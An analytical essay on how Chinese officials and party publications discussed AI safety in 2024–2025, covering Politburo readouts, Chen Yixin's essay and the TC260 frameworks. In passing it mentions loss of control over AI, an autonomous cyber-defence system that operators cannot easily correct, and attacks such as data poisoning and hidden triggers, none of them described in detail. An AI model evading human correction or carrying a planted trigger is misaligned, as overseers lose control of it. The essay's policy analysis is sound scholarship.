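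The readout addressed political security in a separate sentence, before public safety, and did not mention AI in that sentence. The National Security Commission had discussed AI together with political security at its May 2023 meeting. By 2025 the leadership was also treating AI as a hazard to the public, while the internet regulator continued to police chatbot output.

On 25 February, three days before the session, the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan to replace the 2005 version. Concordia AI reports that the plan lists AI safety with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies among the risks that officials need to monitor. This more practical link between AI safety and disasters supports Sheehan's reading of article 51 better than anything in the study guide.

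### Franker essays in other journals

Two essays from the same months discuss catastrophe more openly. The first, published in the journal *Contemporary China and World* in December 2024, is by researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. According to Concordia AI, the researchers acknowledge that scientific innovations could trigger catastrophes, and they want to stop people from using AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They expect AI safety to be a "key area of work for the next five years" because of the plenum's clause. Like the study guide's compilers, they reject "development first, governance later", but they also consider developing AI more slowly than other countries a security risk. They do not explicitly discuss loss of control.

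Lu Chuanying's 2024 essay had mostly praised Xi's global initiative, but his article in *People's Tribune* on 5 February 2025 was bolder. Lu, by then at Tongji University, argued that the national security agenda must include the risks AI poses to humanity's survival. He also warned against using systems that nobody can fully explain in decisions such as the command of nuclear weapons. According to Concordia AI, he wanted an institution to coordinate safety work among government, companies and researchers, and named the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. Within a week, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced a China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. It claimed government backing, though no official had publicly confirmed this by the spring.

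The *People's Daily* manages *People's Tribune*, so Lu was writing for a mainstream party publication, and party editors were evidently willing to print the words "existential risk". It is unknown whether the editors of *Qiushi*, *Study Times* or *Guangming Daily* also printed them in these months. The first confirmed discussion of AI risk in any of the three after the plenum is a paragraph by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in *Qiushi* in April 2025.

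## The Politburo session of April 2025 and the articles around it

On 15 April 2025, ten days before the Politburo met to study AI for the second time, Chen Yixin published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*. The essay covers terrorism, espionage and Taiwanese independence, according to Concordia AI. Chen mentions AI near the start, where he describes "changes unseen in a century", Xi's phrase for the current shifts in world power. One paragraph there is about technology, and AI is the only technology he names in it.

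### Chen Yixin's four points

In that paragraph Chen makes four points:

- AI is going through "explosive" development and is changing society more deeply and widely than ever before.
- It sharpens competition between countries, and advanced nations are maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up.
- AI and other new technologies bring growing safety risks, since they could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies are governed.
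- China needs stronger risk assessment and prevention, so that these technologies are "safe, reliable and controllable".

Concordia AI thinks the stock phrase in the last point suggests that Chen is worried about loss of control, but the word "controllable" is weak evidence for that. Tan Tieniu used the same three adjectives in 2018 while dismissing the idea of robot rule, and the phrase is now so standard that a minister writing about AI would attract more notice by omitting it than by using it.

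Chen's other writing gives little support to Concordia AI's case. His ministry listed other kinds of AI risk in 2023, and in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, his earlier essay on Xi's security doctrine, he stressed technological self-reliance. In September 2025 he wrote in a magazine run by the internet regulator that foreign suppression of China's cyber industry and attempts to block its international cooperation were the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, 2025).

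Still, Chen connects the phrase to risk assessment, and China's shortage of advanced chips is obvious without one, so he probably means that the state should keep the technology and its social effects under control. That would cover an AI system that its operators cannot stop, but also a wave of fake news. The essay shows that the minister counts AI among the forces changing China's security, but it is weak evidence that he fears losing control of AI.

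### The session of 25 April

The official subject of the Politburo session was how to strengthen the "development and supervision" of AI. The Chinese term for supervision, *jianguan*, also appears in the Third Plenum's clause. The headline in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), which sets a translation beside the Chinese text, mentions self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly development", but not supervision.

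Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The readout records only that he explained the subject and made recommendations. Zheng works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and Concordia AI notes that he has rarely discussed large models in public. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Helen Toner of CSET takes the choice of speaker as another sign that the Politburo has no special interest in recent developments such as large language models.

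An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk concludes nearly the opposite, writing that both of the experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI have been vocal about its risks. The contributor places them closer to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe, than to sceptics of such warnings. The evidence for Gao Wen's concern is a paper he co-wrote three years after his lecture. There is less evidence for Zheng's. He has called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that technology has caused disasters before. But he has also named giving machines "self-awareness, emotions" and the ability to reflect as one of the field's three great challenges, and people who fear losing control of AI do not usually make that a goal.

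The lecturer's own views may matter little. Party officials work with the expert to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities, which can take three months and up to three rehearsals, according to the same contributor. If this lecture took three months to prepare, work on it began in January 2025, when new models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had caught the leadership's attention.

Most of Xi's speech is about catching up. He admitted "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, and asked for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He counted China's data, its complete industrial system and its huge market as strengths. He wanted companies to lead innovation, with help from tax policy, government procurement and AI lessons at every stage of schooling. He ended by offering to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

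Just before that offer, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical standards. He also told them to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, so as to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

The translators chose to repeat "unprecedented". In Chinese, Xi called the opportunities 前所未有 (never having existed before) and the risks 前所未遇 (never encountered before), so he was describing the risks as new, but not necessarily as enormous. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), the official English version, keeps this distinction by translating the second phrase as "risks and challenges not seen before".

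### Three official wordings on risk

The table shows this passage alongside the two earlier party texts. The 2018 translation is DigiChina's, the 2024 translation is the official one, and the 2025 translation is CSIS's.

| Party text | How it describes the risk | What officials should do |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, October 2018 | "potential risks in the development of AI" | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social issues; develop laws, institutions and ethical principles |
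| Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | No description | "institute oversight systems" for AI safety |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Speed up laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards; build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |

In 2018 the Party described the risks of AI as "potential", but at the April 2025 Politburo session it said AI was already bringing them and that officials had to act quickly. Concordia AI calls the session's passage on safety one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. In the DigiChina forum, Concordia AI staff members Wagner and Zhou stress that safety got a whole paragraph.

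The paragraph on risk is clearly not longer than its 2018 predecessor, though, and the rest of the speech is much shorter. In CSIS's translation, the paragraph takes up about 65 of the roughly 530 words on Xi's speech, compared with about 75 of 1,000 in DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout. These counts are not exactly comparable because they come from different translators.

Xi's advisers had precedents for the sequence of monitoring, warning and response. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks it echoes a document that the new China AI Safety and Development Association circulated in Paris in February, which mentions "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity. Wagner and Zhou point to more ordinary sources, noting that similar mechanisms appear in China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025.

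The emergency plan is the more likely model, because it is a state document and already covered AI safety. The standards committee TC260 followed the same approach in September 2025, when it published guidelines for AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI, they cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. Companies have to prepare response teams, run drills and report serious incidents to regulators. The guidelines do not cover loss of control over AI.

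In the 2025 readout, Xi不 used *zizhu kekong*, the more exact term for freedom from foreign suppliers, when he spoke about chips and software. Three paragraphs later, on risk, he used the stock phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", so the phrase probably refers here mainly to something other than independence from foreign suppliers. This supports a safety reading better than anything in Chen's essay does.

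It remains unclear what Xi meant by the risks. He did not mention generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence, and he gave no example of harm. Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed extreme risks. Toner finds it notable that the message had changed so little despite large changes in the technology.

### A safety signal or an industrial one

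In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment goes furthest in reading the passage as a statement about safety. He calls it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expects regulatory action soon. Concordia AI and the ChinaTalk contributor also see a stronger signal than before, but with more reservations. Wagner and Zhou write that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They doubt it will speed up the standards bodies, which already had detailed work plans.

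Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, picks out very different passages. It presents the call for home-grown chips and software as bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, its Chinese rival. It also sees a wish to spread AI through the economy much faster. It reads the closing paragraph on international cooperation as a clever answer to a draft American rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. It translates the risk paragraph in full but does not comment on it.

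Two contributors to the forum are close to this view. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks China's leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that the passage on chips is a response to it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, sees a plan to compete with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute is less sure that AGI is off the agenda. She thinks policymakers would quietly accept it if it were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms, but her evidence is the common use of the term "paradigm shift", which Xi applied to scientific research.

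Sinocism is right about the main message. Xi spent most of the speech on development, and the headline is about self-reliance and applications. Cadres would have taken the readout mainly as an instruction to find uses for AI rather than to restrain it. The safety reading, which concerns the narrower question of what had changed since 2018, is also right.

Singer also believes Xi borrowed his description of AI as a "global public good" from a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists made at a 2024 meeting on AI safety in Venice. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks some influence is possible but points out that the scientists were calling AI *safety* a public good. Xi was talking about AI itself, in a passage about spreading it to poorer countries, and the Chinese word he used means "international", not "global". The phrase is therefore better evidence of China's diplomacy than of its leaders'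 fears.

The ChinaTalk contributor suggests judging the leadership by its actions, and the first actions were modest. On the day of the session, the national standards administration released three standards for the security of generative AI, covering 31 risks that include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025), an early technical document behind one of the standards had mentioned deception, self-replication and help with malware or weapons, but the drafters removed these risks before the first public draft and did not restore them.

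In May the State Council, China's cabinet, published a legislative plan that promised only to advance "legislative work" on AI, whereas its plans for 2023 and 2024 had mentioned a draft AI Law. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the scholars' draft laws, argued in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the government still intended to legislate on AI but would first amend existing laws and issue small, targeted rules. Zhang may well be right, but this is not the burst of regulation that Singer expected. Officials must have prepared much of the plan before Xi spoke, so it is an imperfect test of how they responded to him.

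The government's first white paper on national security, published on 12 May, fits the speech better. It lists AI among more than twenty fields of security, whereas the party's 2024 study guide had left it out. It also calls for AI safety evaluation, management by level of risk and rapid response. Like the speech, it names no specific danger from AI.

### What writers took from the session

*Qiushi*'s English-language pages reprinted Xinhua's translation of the readout on 29 April, without commentary. No confirmed article in *Qiushi*, *Study Times* or *Guangming Daily* between then and December sets out to explain the session. The record is incomplete, so this does not suggest that the editors ignored Xi's speech. Two *Study Times* articles from these months deal with related subjects.

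Han Honggui, dean of computer science at Beijing University of Technology, wrote an essay on AI and cybersecurity in the autumn. According to Concordia AI's summary, he argues that conventional defences are too slow and too dependent on fixed rules. Many recognise malicious software by comparing it with a database of known samples, and AI can keep rewriting the software so that it never matches. AI-driven attacks can also spread across networks, so that one compromised machine sets off a chain reaction.

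Han also treats AI models as targets. Attackers can corrupt the data a model learns from, craft inputs that fool it, or plant a hidden trigger in it. He recommends training models on such attacks, watermarking, better data protection and more transparency. For networks in general, he wants defences that predict attacks and adapt without human intervention.

Han's essay overlaps somewhat with Xi's call for monitoring and early warning, though it may not have been a response to it. Han says much less about preventing people from misusing AI. His main remedy, a defence system that keeps learning and acts on its own, also fits poorly with the word "controllable". Such a system may be quicker than any human operator, but an operator will find it harder to predict and correct, and Han's proposals do not seem to address this.

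By 8 December, more than seven months after the April session, ministers had a newer document to explain, the Fourth Plenum's proposals for the next five-year plan. Chen (2025) discussed the proposals in *Study Times* that day. He described the plenum's political, theoretical, practical and global significance but did not mention AI under any of these headings. He wanted "high-level security" to protect high-quality development, a formula that could apply to almost any field.

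In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu Qichao, who heads a think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, quotes the sentence in Xi's April speech that tells officials to face up to the gaps, advance innovation, improve oversight and seize the initiative. He does not quote the paragraph on unprecedented risks. The article first appeared in *Frontiers* (issue 9, 2025), the academic edition of *People's Tribune*, so it falls outside the three publications.

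This choice suits Zhu's subject, the use of AI by the security services. He wants AI to process intelligence, monitor borders, protect infrastructure and help commanders make decisions, and many of his examples are American systems that already do such work. Xi had used the language of early warning to describe how officials should monitor AI, but Zhu applies it to AI that detects threats.

Zhu warns that nobody can fully explain how deep neural networks reach their decisions, that groups of interacting AI systems may behave unpredictably, and that automated decisions make it harder to hold anyone accountable. His remedies include explainable AI, audits of algorithms, levels of supervision that depend on how AI is used, and a "negative list" for core areas of national security. He also reports, without much alarm, that AI systems have become "decision-making subjects" in some military and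 cyber settings. If these systems are as opaque as he says, the state most needs a way to overrule them in such settings.

### The measures of late 2025

In September 2025 TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, both under the internet regulator, published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to standards and perhaps regulation. Its drafters went well beyond the confirmed articles, warning that terrorists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI. They also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations where people might lose control of a system. Their scheme for grading risks meets Chen's request in April for stronger risk assessment. The AI article that the legislature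 added to the Cybersecurity Law in October also meets that request in general terms, but it puts no new duties on AI developers, and neither Chen nor Han is known to have asked for the amendment. According to *AI Safety in China*, a comprehensive AI law was still possible but not urgent at the end of the year. A think tank under the industry ministry had just ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it judged the harm to be very severe but unlikely in the near term. Whether the government had changed either position by late 2026 is unconfirmed.
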